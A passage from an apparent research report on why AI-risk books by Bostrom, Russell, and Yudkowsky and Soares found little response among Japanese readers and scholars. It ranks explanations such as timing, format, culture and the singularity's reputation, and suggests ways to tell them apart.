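### Friendly robots

Many people think warnings about AI seemed foreign to Japanese readers because they grew up with kind robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon. The main weakness of this explanation is that Matsuo's book about machines overtaking people did well in the same culture. The explanation also can't account for any change between the response to Russell's translation in 2021 and the response to Yudkowsky and Soares in 2026, because readers in both years had grown up with the same stories.

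### Which explanations have the most support?

Timing is the best-supported explanation, provided it means the arrival of alarming events. There is much weaker evidence that the public had tired of AI and ignored the books until ChatGPT revived its interest. Format comes second, but only as an explanation of sales. The lack of a Japanese supporter comes third. Mizutani's post makes it plausible that a supporter would have helped, but he had the benefit of a worried audience.

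The focus on jobs and coexistence ranks fourth, because there is good evidence that it existed but little that it kept anyone from reading Bostrom. The singularity's poor reputation ranks fifth overall, though it might rank second for scholars alone, since it fits what they wrote and price doesn't. Culture ranks last. This order rests mostly on one printing figure, a few library counts and what a few people wrote in 2026, so one good set of sales figures could easily change it.

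Several of the explanations cannot yet be separated. Events and supporters arrived together in 2026, so nobody can tell how widely Mizutani's post would have spread in a less eventful year. The effect of format is also hard to distinguish from that of the author's nationality, because shinsho are mostly by Japanese authors and the three translations were full-size, expensive books. Comparing a short, cheap translation of a warning with a long one published in the same year would help, but no such pair turned up.

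The focus on coexistence and the singularity's bad reputation are the hardest explanations to tell apart. Either would lead a scholar to write about AI without discussing Bostrom, so they cannot be distinguished from published work alone. Most of the scholars concerned were publishing or teaching until recently, and a short questionnaire about whether they had read the three books and what they had expected to find in them would be more informative than another search of the catalogues.
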